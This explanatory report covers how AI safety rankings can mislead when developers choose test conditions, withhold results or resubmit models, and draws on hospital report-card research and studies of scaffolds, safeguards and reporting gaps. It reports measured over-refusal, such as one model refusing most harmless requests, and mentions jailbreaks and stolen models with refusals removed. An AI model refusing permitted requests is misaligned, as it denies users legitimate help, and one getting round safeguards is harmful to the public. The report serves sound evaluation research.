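# Ranking AI developers fairly on safety tests when they know more than the evaluator

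## Why raw safety scores can rank AI developers wrongly

A safety ranking orders AI developers, meaning companies and research groups that build AI models, by how safely their models behave in tests. The evaluator is whoever designs the tests or compiles the ranking. Some evaluators run every test themselves, while others collect results from the developers' own tests. The ranking's readers might include companies choosing a model to build on, officials deciding whom to inspect, journalists, and developers comparing themselves with rivals. Most of them will look at the order without reading how it was produced.

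People rely on published scores even when those scores are incomplete. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) let participants delegate decisions to AI systems chosen from a pool of ten, some of them poor. Participants who could see each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data still avoided the poor systems at high rates, and the gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. Those scores measured accuracy, not safety, but people would presumably follow a misleading safety ranking just as readily and choose the wrong developers.

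A typical safety evaluation gives a model prompts or tasks in which something could go wrong. A human or automated judge marks each response safe or unsafe, and the score is the share marked safe. The score describes how the model behaved on those tasks in that set-up. A test condition is any feature of a test that can change the measured result, such as the type of prompt, the language, the tools the model can use, the number of attempts, or whether safeguards like content filters are on. For example, a model has more chances to do damage in an agent test, where it works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, than in a chat test, where it only answers messages.

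Suppose developer A's models respond safely in 98% of chat tests and 80% of agent tests, while developer B's do so in 96% and 70%. A is better at both. But most of A's tests are agent tests and nearly all of B's are chat tests, so B gets the higher raw score.

| Developer | Safe in chat tests | Safe in agent tests | Mix of tests | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 80% | 20% chat, 80% agent | 83.6% |
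| B | 96% | 70% | 90% chat, 10% agent | 93.4% |

The raw average for A is 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 80 = 83.6, and for B it is 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 70 = 93.4. B ranks first by almost ten points, even though it is worse in both conditions. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Running more tests in the same proportions won't fix it, because the mix of tests causes it, not noise. A less lopsided mix can also cause it. With A's record unchanged, B moves ahead as soon as chats make up about 52% of its tests. This can happen without any dishonesty by B. For example, B might sell a chatbot and A a coding agent, and each might have chosen the tests that suited its product.

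### Four ways for the order to go wrong

The ranking in the table reverses because the two developers have different mixes of conditions. This error is the easiest to repair, because an evaluator who knows the mixes can reweight both developers' scores to a common mix.

Conditions that the evaluator cannot see are harder to account for. Suppose the agent tests come in short and long versions, and the record doesn't distinguish them. A is safe in 92% of short tasks and 68% of long ones, and B in 90% and 50%, so an even split gives them agent scores of 80% and 70%. If A's tests were evenly split but B's were all short, A would still score 80% but B would score 90%. B would then rank ahead because of an unrecorded difference in task length, even though every entry in the record is correct and even if both developers have the same share of agent tests.

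Developers can also distort a ranking through selective disclosure, which means publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show. If B publishes its chat score but not its agent score, a table that averages only the available scores will show 96% for B and 89% for A, which published both. Erlei and colleagues point out that suppliers of AI systems generally have an incentive to reveal favourable information and hide the rest.

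A developer can get a higher score by luck if it submits repeatedly. On a chat test of 100 prompts, a model whose true rate is 96% will score 98% or better about 23% of the time. If B submits ten equally safe versions of this model, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one matches or beats A's 98% is about 93%. B can then put that version forward, even though it is no safer than the others.

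These errors can occur together, and they share a cause in information asymmetry, which means the developer knows something relevant about conditions or results that the evaluator does not. B knows how long its agent tasks were, what it left out and how many versions it tried. This asymmetry would do limited harm if the developer had no reason to use it, so the problem also depends on what the score rewards.

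A scoring rule is incentive-compatible when the developer's best choice for its own score is also what the evaluator wants. The raw average does not meet this condition. Suppose B has a month to improve its 93.4%. The evaluator wants B to raise its agent safety from 70% to 80%, but that would take hard work and add only one point to the score, because agent tests make up a tenth of B's mix. B would gain 2.6 points by dropping agent tests altogether.

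Rank preservation means that a better developer never sits below a worse one. A beats B in every condition, and a score that never reverses such a pair preserves ranks uniformly. In most real pairs, neither developer will win in every condition. Suppose developer C scores 99% on chats and 60% on agents. Whether A or C is safer depends on what people use the models for, so the evaluator has to state a reference population, the mix of conditions for which the ranking is meant to hold. A leads C unless chats make up more than about 95% of that mix. A score that orders developers correctly for the stated mix preserves ranks in the relative sense. The raw average doesn't preserve ranks even in the uniform sense, because it puts B above A.

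### The hospital report cards

Hospitals have a long record of avoiding hard cases when they are ranked. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) models the hospital case formally, with a "principal" who sets the score and an "agent" who responds to it (here the hospital, unrelated to agent tests). The paper mentions that the same problem arises with schools and restaurants. Applying the model to a safety evaluator as principal and an AI developer as agent is an extension of it, and the evidence that follows concerns surgeons.

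In December 1990 the New York Department of Health began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. It gave both the raw rate and a risk-adjusted rate, which corrected for how ill the hospital's patients were according to the data on file. Figures for individual surgeons followed in 1992, and that November a Pennsylvania state council published risk-adjusted death rates for both hospitals and surgeons. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives this account, whereas Wang and colleagues treat the published figures as plain averages over the treated patients. If both states had already tried to correct for the mix of patients, the case is a stronger warning than the example of A and B, because hospitals could still have reason to select patients after the evaluator had adjusted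 for everything it could see.

Dranove and colleagues explain why. A doctor knows more about the patient than even a detailed database does, and can turn away people whose poor prospects the adjustment will miss. Weak surgeons have an additional motive to avoid sick patients, because their results on healthy patients look almost as good as anyone's. (B is in the same position, since it trails A by two points on chats and by ten on agents.) The cards also often rested on small samples, so a few unlucky deaths could drop a surgeon to the bottom of the list. This gives a cautious surgeon a reason to refuse unpredictable cases even if the adjustment is right on average.

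To find out how hospitals responded to report cards, Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994, about 1.77 million with heart attacks and 968,000 who had bypass surgery. They took the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards were introduced and subtracted the change in other states over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. It works only if nothing else made the two states depart from the trend they shared with the others. The choice of patients matters because hospitals can influence who gets bypass surgery but not which heart attack patients they treat. Bypass surgery is usually elective, so a surgeon can decline to operate. A heart attack is an emergency, and the patient nearly always stays at the hospital where he or she first arrived.

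Dranove and colleagues measured how sick patients were beforehand by their hospital spending in the year before admission. Among bypass patients in the two report-card states, average prior spending fell from $4,850 in 1990 to $4,511 in 1994, about 7%. It fell by 1.6% in Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, and hardly moved across all other states. In the regressions, the severity of bypass patients' illness in the report-card states fell by roughly 4% to 5% relative to the rest of the country. Heart attack patients showed no such drop. Surgeons were operating on healthier people, even though the pool of people with heart disease had not become healthier.

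They were also operating more. A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and the entire increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients did not get more bypasses, and they got fewer angioplasties, the main alternative, in which a doctor opens the artery with a balloon. Their outcomes also got worse, with readmissions for heart failure rising by about 2.3 percentage points against an average rate of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points against 5.5%. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Deaths among sicker patients rose by 0.82 points under one assumption about when the New York cards took effect, but did not change significantly under the other. Spending also rose, but that result is not significant when the comparison is with the three neighbouring states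 alone.

The report cards had one clear benefit. Sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which suggests that the cards helped match hard cases to capable surgeons. Dranove and colleagues weighed this against the other effects and concluded that the cards did net harm, at least in the short run. They had at most four years of data after publication began, and they acknowledge that investment in quality might bring benefits later.

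The same programme looked good to those who counted only the operations, which should worry anyone who compiles a ranking. When Dranove and colleagues reran their analysis on bypass patients alone, one-year mortality fell by about a percentage point, in line with earlier studies that had praised the cards. The best-known figure of this kind is a 41% fall in New York's risk-adjusted bypass mortality, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) still cites it as evidence of benefit. Some of that fall may well be better surgery, but it is a before-and-after figure for people who got an operation, and it leaves out anyone a surgeon turned away.

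Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality of Care?*, dispute that selection took place. They studied Pennsylvania from 1990 to 1992, when surgeons already had reason to improve their future scores but patients could not yet see any. The cards lowered bypass mortality by only 0.05 percentage points. Better surgery and healthier patients would both have lowered it, so Chen and Meinecke infer that neither happened. But their study period ends roughly when Dranove and colleagues start counting the Pennsylvania cards as effective, so both findings could be right.

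Evidence that doctors avoid high-risk patients has turned up elsewhere, though. Karen Joynt and colleagues studied angioplasty after heart attacks between 2002 and 2010. They compared 49,660 Medicare patients in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which published results, with 48,142 in other states in the region that didn't (American College of Cardiology, *Association of Public Reporting for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention With Utilization and Outcomes*, 2012). Patients in the publishing states got the procedure less often, and the gap was widest for those at highest risk (Journal Watch, *PCI Utilization Lower in States with Public Reporting of Outcomes*, 2012). Overall mortality was no different. Leivaditis and colleagues cite a survey in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to take a high-risk bypass patient, whose outcome the state would publish,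 than an equally risky patient having an operation the state didn't report on. They call risk aversion the most consistently documented side effect of public reporting.

The literature is divided on whether public reporting leaves patients worse off. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019) note in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* that systematic reviews find mostly positive effects on clinical outcomes, but that the studies vary so much that the average is hard to interpret. The evidence that selection occurs is therefore much stronger than the evidence of lasting harm.

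The design of a report card may also affect how much patient selection it provokes. Chen (2011), in *Why are health care report cards so bad (good)?*, showed in a theoretical model that when all providers face the same distribution of illness among their patients, existing types of report card can reveal quality without causing selection. When the distributions differ, even a good provider may have to turn away patients to show that it is good. Dranove and colleagues suspected that the problem with the New York and Pennsylvania cards was that they reported on everyone who had the operation instead of everyone who had the disease. The researchers found no robust sign of selection in California and Wisconsin, which reported by illness, but they doubted that those cards had much influence on doctors.

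## Deciding which test conditions must be recorded

An evaluator can correct only for conditions that somebody recorded, as the hospital report cards showed. A safety test has too many conditions to record them all, but a condition should be recorded if changing it could change the order in which two developers rank.

Some test conditions change every model's score by about the same amount. These don't distort the ranking if all developers took the test under them, but they do if only some did. Other conditions change some models' scores more than others, or in opposite directions. The ranking then depends on the condition even when everyone takes an identical test, so the evaluator needs a reference population to decide which ranking to use.

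### How scaffolds reorder models

A scaffold is the software around a model that decides what text the model receives, which tools it can use and how many times it runs. Most safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) test a model without a scaffold, while many products use one. To measure the difference, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models: Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. These were the versions available in February 2026, so the exact numbers may not hold for newer models.

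The questions came from four sets. BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias, often with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown". TruthfulQA (817) asks about things many people get wrong. Another 500 prompts, from XSTest and OR-Bench, check whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound harmful. The last 500 test for sycophancy by having a user state an opinion, and the model passes if it doesn't pick the answer the user would like.

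Each model took these tests in four configurations. In the direct configuration, it received the question in a single call. In ReAct, it could alternate between reasoning and using a tool for up to five rounds, with only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt available. In the multi-agent configuration, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, which the first copy could then revise once. In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate worker calls answered these without access to the original question, and a final call with the full question combined the answers.

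Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and the paper lists later departures from the plan. Software scored the multiple-choice answers, about 81% of the total, against an answer key. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the refusal prompts blind, after an earlier step had removed traces of the scaffold, the model's reasoning and anything that identified the model.

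Across 60,112 responses, the share that were safe was 75.9% in the direct configuration, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The map-reduce share was 7.3 points lower than in the direct configuration (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions. The other two scaffolds stayed within 2 points of the direct score, the margin Gringras had set in advance for treating configurations as equivalent.

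These averages hide large differences between models. Under map-reduce, safety on TruthfulQA fell by between 1 and 38 points, depending on the model. On sycophancy the average barely moved, but Llama 4 improved by 18.8 points and Opus got worse by 16.8. On the refusal prompts the average rose by 8.4 points, which combines a gain and a loss. GPT-5.2 refused far fewer harmless requests (37.1% instead of 57.1%), while Llama 4 refused fewer harmful ones (83.2% instead of 94.4%).

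The order of the models changed too. The table shows the share of safe responses across all four benchmarks for the five models with complete data. The scores in the scaffold columns are the direct scores plus the published changes.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 72.6% | 69.5% | 66.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 70.1% | 69.0% | 66.8% |
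| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 71.2% | 70.8% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 69.4% | 70.8% | 67.9% |

Opus stays first throughout, while Llama 4 moves from last place to second under map-reduce. Its lead over Mistral and GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, but DeepSeek goes from 3 points ahead of Llama 4 to almost 13 behind. The multi-agent scaffold seemed to do no harm on average, but it narrows the range of scores among the lower four models from about 6 points to 2.

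Gemini 3 Pro is missing from the table because a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered its sycophancy questions, and Gringras had to discard those 2,000 records. An evaluator who recorded only which model the tester had requested would not have noticed the substitution. On the remaining three benchmarks, Gemini's average in the direct configuration was 89.6%, while Opus's comes to about 94%. Opus's published average is 85.2% because it also includes sycophancy, by far the lowest-scoring of the four benchmarks. A reader who compared the two published averages would therefore wrongly rank Gemini above Opus, just as with developers A and B.

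Part of the drop in safety scores under map-reduce comes from the test itself. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the worker calls almost never received the options. When Gringras restored the options in a rerun on 200 questions, Opus recovered 91% of its loss, DeepSeek 66%, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. The 7.3-point drop is therefore not a clean measure of how much less safe the models became. The record should include the text that reached the model at each step as well as the name of the scaffold.

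Answer format matters even without a scaffold that breaks up the question. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The leader on sycophancy also changed, with GPT-5.2 ahead of Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% on multiple choice and Opus ahead by 75.0% to 60.0% on open-ended questions. The evidence for this reversal is limited, because it comes from only 70 questions and Opus led on the main study's 500 multiple-choice questions. An answer key scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to format.

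The scoring method is also a test condition. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it answers, so a rule that took the last valid answer in each response raised its BBQ score from 76.7% to 93.0%, while the other models' scores hardly changed. In a side experiment, a faulty rule counted the pronoun "I" as an answer letter and produced a 48-point gap between two scaffolds. Fixing the rule reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras also compared the AI judge with a detector that looks for typical refusal phrases. Using the detector would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings.

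Gringras proposes that developers publish a scorecard with each model. It includes a table of safety rates, with a row for each kind of safety and a column for each deployment configuration. It also gives each configuration a "number needed to harm", the number of queries per extra unsafe response (14 for map-reduce). A stamp records whether the testers registered their analysis, blinded the scorers, cross-checked the scores and tried alternative analyses.

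The scorecard deliberately has no overall score. Gringras estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably a model's average would carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds, and got 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. With so few models tested, the composite could be worthless or very good. Anyone who wants a ranking has to depart from Gringras and use some kind of total. But the matrix is still the right thing to store, because a total can be computed from it but not the other way around.

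A replication would be useful. Gringras built most of the testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, although the drop under map-reduce is still 5.6 points when Opus is excluded. The scaffolds were simpler than those companies deploy. The benchmarks also don't cover help with weapons, cyberattacks or deception, where scaffolds could have a larger or smaller effect.

### Before and after safeguards

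Turning safeguards on or off changes what a test measures. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes tests before safety measures from tests after them. With safeguards off, a test measures what the model could do for someone who got round them, for instance with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards), by retraining the model or by stealing it. With safeguards on, it measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests, including under attack. A model can pass a test with safeguards on because the safeguards are good, or because it doesn't know enough to be dangerous. If it passes because it lacks knowledge, the result is weak evidence about the developer's next, more capable model.

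Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four older models. They first measured knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a set of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that are mild enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70% to 75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other three with fewer than 15%.

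o1 ties with GPT-4o as the most dangerous model by knowledge, but it belongs with the safer group by compliance. Both results matter because someone who uses o1 through OpenAI's servers will mostly get refusals, while someone who stole the model could remove the refusals and keep the knowledge. The case study is only a demonstration, though. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the knowledge test as a stand-in, and they chose their thresholds for concern (60% accuracy and 20% compliance) arbitrarily.

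Developers have differed in whether they report results with safeguards on, off, or both. When Bowen and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had published both for o1. Anthropic had used "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term, and had given no results with safeguards on. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only tests with safeguards on. A table that put Anthropic's and Google's figures in one column would compare measurements of different things. The record also has to be more specific than "on" or "off", because a developer might remove its content filter but leave the model's refusal training in place.

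### Counting attempts

In the earlier example, Developer A's models respond safely in 98% of chat tests. Suppose each test is an attack, so attacks succeed 2% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^*k*, which is about 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100. An evaluator who counts a request as safe only if the model withstands ten attempts would report A as 82% safe. If B submits its single-attempt score of 96%, B ranks first by 14 points, even though a single attack on B is twice as likely to succeed.

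Real attempts aren't independent. A request that works once usually exploits a weakness and will probably work again. A request that fails may keep failing, especially if the tester sets the model's temperature (the randomness of its output) to zero, since repeated answers are then nearly identical. Attackers also learn from failures and change their approach, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula implies. If the provider bans suspicious accounts, later attempts are less likely to succeed.

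The number of attempts can change the developers' ranking as well as their failure rates, even if both took exactly the same test. Suppose B's 4% failure rate comes from a fixed 4% of requests that always succeed, while the rest never do. B's failure rate then stays at 4% however often the attacker repeats a request. If A's failures are random, A is safer on a single attempt but B is safer from the third attempt onwards. A single-attempt average can't show which pattern a model has, so the evaluator needs the result of every attempt on every task.

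### What developers leave out

Developers publish much less than this. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological safety tests that McCaslin and others had proposed. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed. In most cases two analysts judged each test independently, then settled disagreements as a group and invited the companies to object.

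Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were met at least in part by one or more reports, but any single test usually met far fewer. The best-documented tests in the OpenAI and Anthropic reports met 11 criteria at least in part, and the best in Google's met 5. No report met the other seven, which include an example question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and a statement of what result would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues picked these reports because they were among the most detailed, so typical reports presumably meet fewer criteria.

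One of their cases shows how a missing detail can hide a difference between models. OpenAI tested o3 on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, in a format with a single correct choice, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used its recommended format, where the model has to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A higher score on this test is more worrying. OpenAI stated the format but didn't say that an easier format might be hiding the improvement.

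More recent figures suggest that the gaps go well beyond chemistry and biology. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) grouped 101,955 published results by model, benchmark and metric. Of these groups, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings needed to rerun the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. For agent tests, no record included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and developers 0.0%. Some of this may be due to how Reuel and colleagues collected the data, since a setting that appears only in the text of a long report could count as missing. A better collection method would probably narrow the gap but is very unlikely to close it.

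Evaluators also can't learn much by cross-checking scores, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 groups of results that came from several organisations, the results differed by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues applied that threshold without allowing for chance, so some of the differences may be noise.

An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covered topics such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. It scored 186 release reports from developers and 183 later sources for detail, on a scale from 0 to 3. Developers' own reports averaged 0.72 and outside evaluations averaged 2.62. The comparison somewhat favors the outside evaluations because the team searched for outside studies on each topic, so those studies nearly always had something to report, while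 a developer's report got a zero for every topic it skipped. Even so, developers' average was well below 2, the score for a concrete result with limited explanation. Their reporting on bias and environmental costs had also declined over time, partly because developers have incentives to withhold results, which a later section discusses.

Even a full technical description of a test leaves out who did the testing and on what terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report cover six things: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Reports should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The paper scores 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for the scope of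 the evaluation, 1.15 for the method, 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment. The low score for access is the more serious problem for a ranking. An outside tester with two days and a public interface will find fewer failures than one with two months and a version without safeguards, so the developer whose tester had less time and access will look safer.

### The record for each result

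The list below combines fields from STREAM, *Audit Cards* and *Evaluation Cards* with the conditions that changed the ranking of models in Gringras's data and in the arithmetic on attempts. It isn't a published standard. An evaluator should write "not reported" in any field the developer leaves blank, rather than assume a default setting. Few developers will fill in everything at first, so evaluators should insist on the model version, safeguards, scaffold, answer format, attempts, scoring and counts. Without these, nobody can tell which other results a score can be compared with. Checking that the entries are true requires outside access, which is a separate problem.

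| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version requested, the version that actually answered, the access route and the test dates |
| Safeguards | Each safeguard and whether it was on; how the developer made any "low-refusal" version |
| Scaffold and tools | The software and its version, the tools available, and what text reached the model at each step |
| Tasks | The benchmark and its version, number of tasks, languages, task lengths, any subset used, and an example |
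| Answer format | Multiple-choice or open-ended, and any departure from the benchmark's usual method |
| Prompts and elicitation | System prompt, instructions, worked examples, and any extra training to draw out abilities |
| Settings and limits | Temperature, maximum output length, and limits on steps, time and cost |
| Attempts | Number per task, whether later attempts built on earlier ones, and the result of each |
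| Scoring | The rule or judge model, its instructions, its agreement with human scorers, and how it treats empty or unreadable answers |
| Counts | Safe responses and total responses in every condition, by type of task, with the number of runs and the uncertainty |
| Exclusions and other tests | Results left out and why; other versions and conditions that the developer tested |
| Comparison point | Scores of human experts or a common comparison system, and the conditions under which they took the test |
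| Testers | Who ran the test, who chose and paid them, what access and time they had, and who reviewed the work |
| Advance plan | Whether the testers registered a plan before seeing results, and what they changed afterwards |

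## Choosing a score that does not reward picking easy conditions

A ranking needs one score per developer, but even a complete record gives the evaluator only a table of results. Developers will try to improve whichever score the evaluator picks, as developer B could by dropping its agent tests. *On Counterfactual Metrics for Social Welfare* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2024) works out which scores avoid this problem for hospitals. It is the retitled, published version of their 2023 paper on hospital metrics.

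### How the hospital model works

The principal announces a score, then the agent, a hospital, decides whom to treat. Each patient has covariates *x*, characteristics such as age or blood pressure that the hospital knows before it decides. The hospital's treatment rule π(*x*) is 1 if it treats patients with those characteristics and 0 if it turns them away.

Every patient has two potential outcomes, *Y*(1) with treatment and *Y*(0) without it, and higher values are better. Only one of them happens, so the other is counterfactual. Let μ₁(*x*) and μ₀(*x*) be the average treated and untreated outcomes of patients with characteristics *x*. The average gain from treating these patients is τ(*x*) = μ₁(*x*) − μ₀(*x*).

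The principal cares about welfare, the average outcome of all patients, including those the hospital turns away:

*V*(π) = E[μ₀(*X*)] + E[π(*X*) τ(*X*)]

The first term is welfare if the hospital treated nobody, and the second adds the gains of everyone it treats. Welfare is therefore highest when the hospital treats exactly the patients who would gain. Regret is this maximum minus the welfare that results when the hospital maximises its score.

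Wang and colleagues compare three scores:

- The average treated outcome, E[*Y*(1) | treated], is the average result among treated patients, like a raw survival rate after surgery.
- The average treatment effect on the treated, E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | treated], is the average gain among treated patients.
- The total treatment effect, E[π(*X*) τ(*X*)], adds up the gains of the treated patients but divides by the number of all patients, treated or not.

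We use "average outcome", "average gain" and "total gain" as short names. For now, we assume the principal has full information, so it knows the untreated outcome for every kind of patient. We drop that assumption in a later section.

### What each score leads the hospital to do

Propositions 1 to 3 of the paper deal with the incentives these scores create. The reasoning is short if there are finitely many types of patient.

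A hospital scored on its average outcome does best by treating only the type of patient with the highest treated outcome μ₁, because treating anyone else would lower the average, however much it would help them. The score leaves out the untreated outcome μ₀, so the hospital has no reason to check that treatment does any good. If the healthiest patients would do slightly better without surgery, the hospital still gets its best score by operating on them, and welfare ends up lower than if it had treated nobody. The New York and Pennsylvania hospitals shifted toward healthier patients after the report cards.

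The average gain corrects part of this, because the hospital no longer wants to treat people it would harm, as long as there is someone it could help. But the score is still an average, so the hospital does best by treating only the type with the largest gain. Suppose there are ten equally common types, and treatment gains 11 points for one of them and 10 for each of the others. The hospital treats only the first type, which loses 89% of the possible benefit.

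With the total gain, each type of patient adds its own gain to the score without affecting what the others add. The hospital therefore treats everyone with a positive gain, which is also what the principal wants. The total gain equals welfare minus E[μ₀(*X*)], which the hospital can't change, so whatever maximises the score also maximises welfare. Regret is therefore zero, and the score is incentive-compatible.

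The score needs both a total and a baseline. Totaling treated outcomes with no baseline would reward the hospital for treating everyone, including people who would do better without treatment. With a baseline but no total, the hospital would still turn away nine out of ten types of patient.

New York's risk-adjusted death rates are closer to the average gain than to the average outcome. But their baseline was the expected result of surgery, so the comparison couldn't show whether a patient needed surgery.

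Wang and colleagues also simulated the three scores on two data sets, Horse Colic (300 cases) and Stroke Trial (7,264 cases), and compared them on utility (the welfare that results from the hospital's choices), regret and treatment rate. The outcomes were synthetic, which made it possible to calculate true regret. That calculation requires both possible outcomes for each patient, and real records contain only one.

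For the same reason, the simulations illustrate the propositions but don't test how real hospitals behave. Algebra guarantees that the total gain has zero regret in any data set when there is full information. The data affect only how badly the averages do, and the averages do worse when the records are more detailed. If every case had its own combination of characteristics, the best response to either average would be to treat a single case, which is 0.3% of cases in a data set the size of Horse Colic and about 0.01% in one the size of Stroke Trial.

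### From patients to test conditions

When the model is applied to AI, the developer takes the hospital's place. A test condition corresponds to a type of patient, and entering the condition corresponds to treating that type. The treated outcome is the share of the developer's responses that are safe. The baseline is the share of safe responses from one comparison system that the evaluator runs in every condition.

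Suppose there are three equally common conditions. The comparison system scores 95 in the first, 70 in the second and 40 in the third, and the developer's model would score 97, 85 and 50, for gains of 2, 15 and 10 points. The table shows every choice the developer could make. Welfare is the average score across all three conditions if people use the developer's model in the conditions the developer entered and the comparison system elsewhere.

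| Conditions entered | Average outcome | Average gain | Total gain | Welfare | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | **97.0** | 2.0 | 2 | 69.0 | 8.3 |
| Second only | 85.0 | **15.0** | 15 | 73.3 | 4.0 |
| Third only | 50.0 | 10.0 | 10 | 71.7 | 5.7 |
| First and second | 91.0 | 8.5 | 17 | 74.0 | 3.3 |
| First and third | 73.5 | 6.0 | 12 | 72.3 | 5.0 |
| Second and third | 67.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 76.7 | 0.7 |
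| All three | 77.3 | 9.0 | **27** | 77.3 | 0.0 |

(The total gain here is a plain sum over the three conditions. Dividing it by three gives the total treatment effect as Wang and colleagues define it, and doesn't change the developer's choice.)

A developer ranked on its average outcome enters only the first condition, where it is barely better than the comparison system. If ranked on average gain, it enters only the second. Entering every condition would lower its score by almost 20 points on average outcome and 6 on average gain. Only a ranking on total gain rewards it for entering them all.

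The hospital model takes the quality of treatment as fixed, but the scores also differ in which improvements they reward. Suppose the developer could raise its result in the third condition from 50 to 60. Its best average outcome would stay at 97. Its best average gain would rise from 15 to 20, but only if it withdrew from the second condition and entered the third alone. Its total gain would rise from 27 to 37, and it would have no reason to withdraw from any condition.

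Developer B also has a reason to keep its agent tests. Suppose the comparison system is safe in 90% of chat tests and 60% of agent tests, and the reference population is half chats and half agents. B's results of 96% and 70% give it a total gain of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 points, while A's 98% and 80% give it 14. If B dropped its agent tests, its score would fall to 3. The total depends on how common each condition is, which the weighted score in the next section addresses.

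Something close to a common comparison system already exists. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons that tests chatbots on 12 kinds of hazard and grades them from Poor to Excellent. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which adds attacks, three systems received Very Good, meaning they did somewhat better than a reference system, and none received Excellent.

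The attacks are also a real example of a harder condition. All 39 models that MLCommons tested scored worse under attack than in the ordinary safety test. A developer ranked on its average outcome would therefore skip the attacks if it could. If it were ranked on total gain, it would want to enter both tests, provided it beat the reference system in each.

### When developers deploy without testing

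In the hospital model, treatment changes what happens to the patient, whereas a safety test changes nothing for users unless deployment depends on it. When a hospital declines to operate, the patient goes without the operation, but a developer that declines to enter a condition may still sell its model for exactly that use.

This matters most where the developer is worse than the comparison system. Suppose the developer's result in the third condition is 30 instead of 50, which is 10 points below the baseline of 40. Its total across all three conditions would be 2 + 15 − 10 = 7, so it leaves out the third and scores 17. A hospital would be right to do the same, because those patients are better off untreated. But if people still use the developer's model in the third condition, the true total is 7, and the score of 17 omits the harm. The total gain has zero regret only if the model is not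 used in the conditions the developer leaves out.

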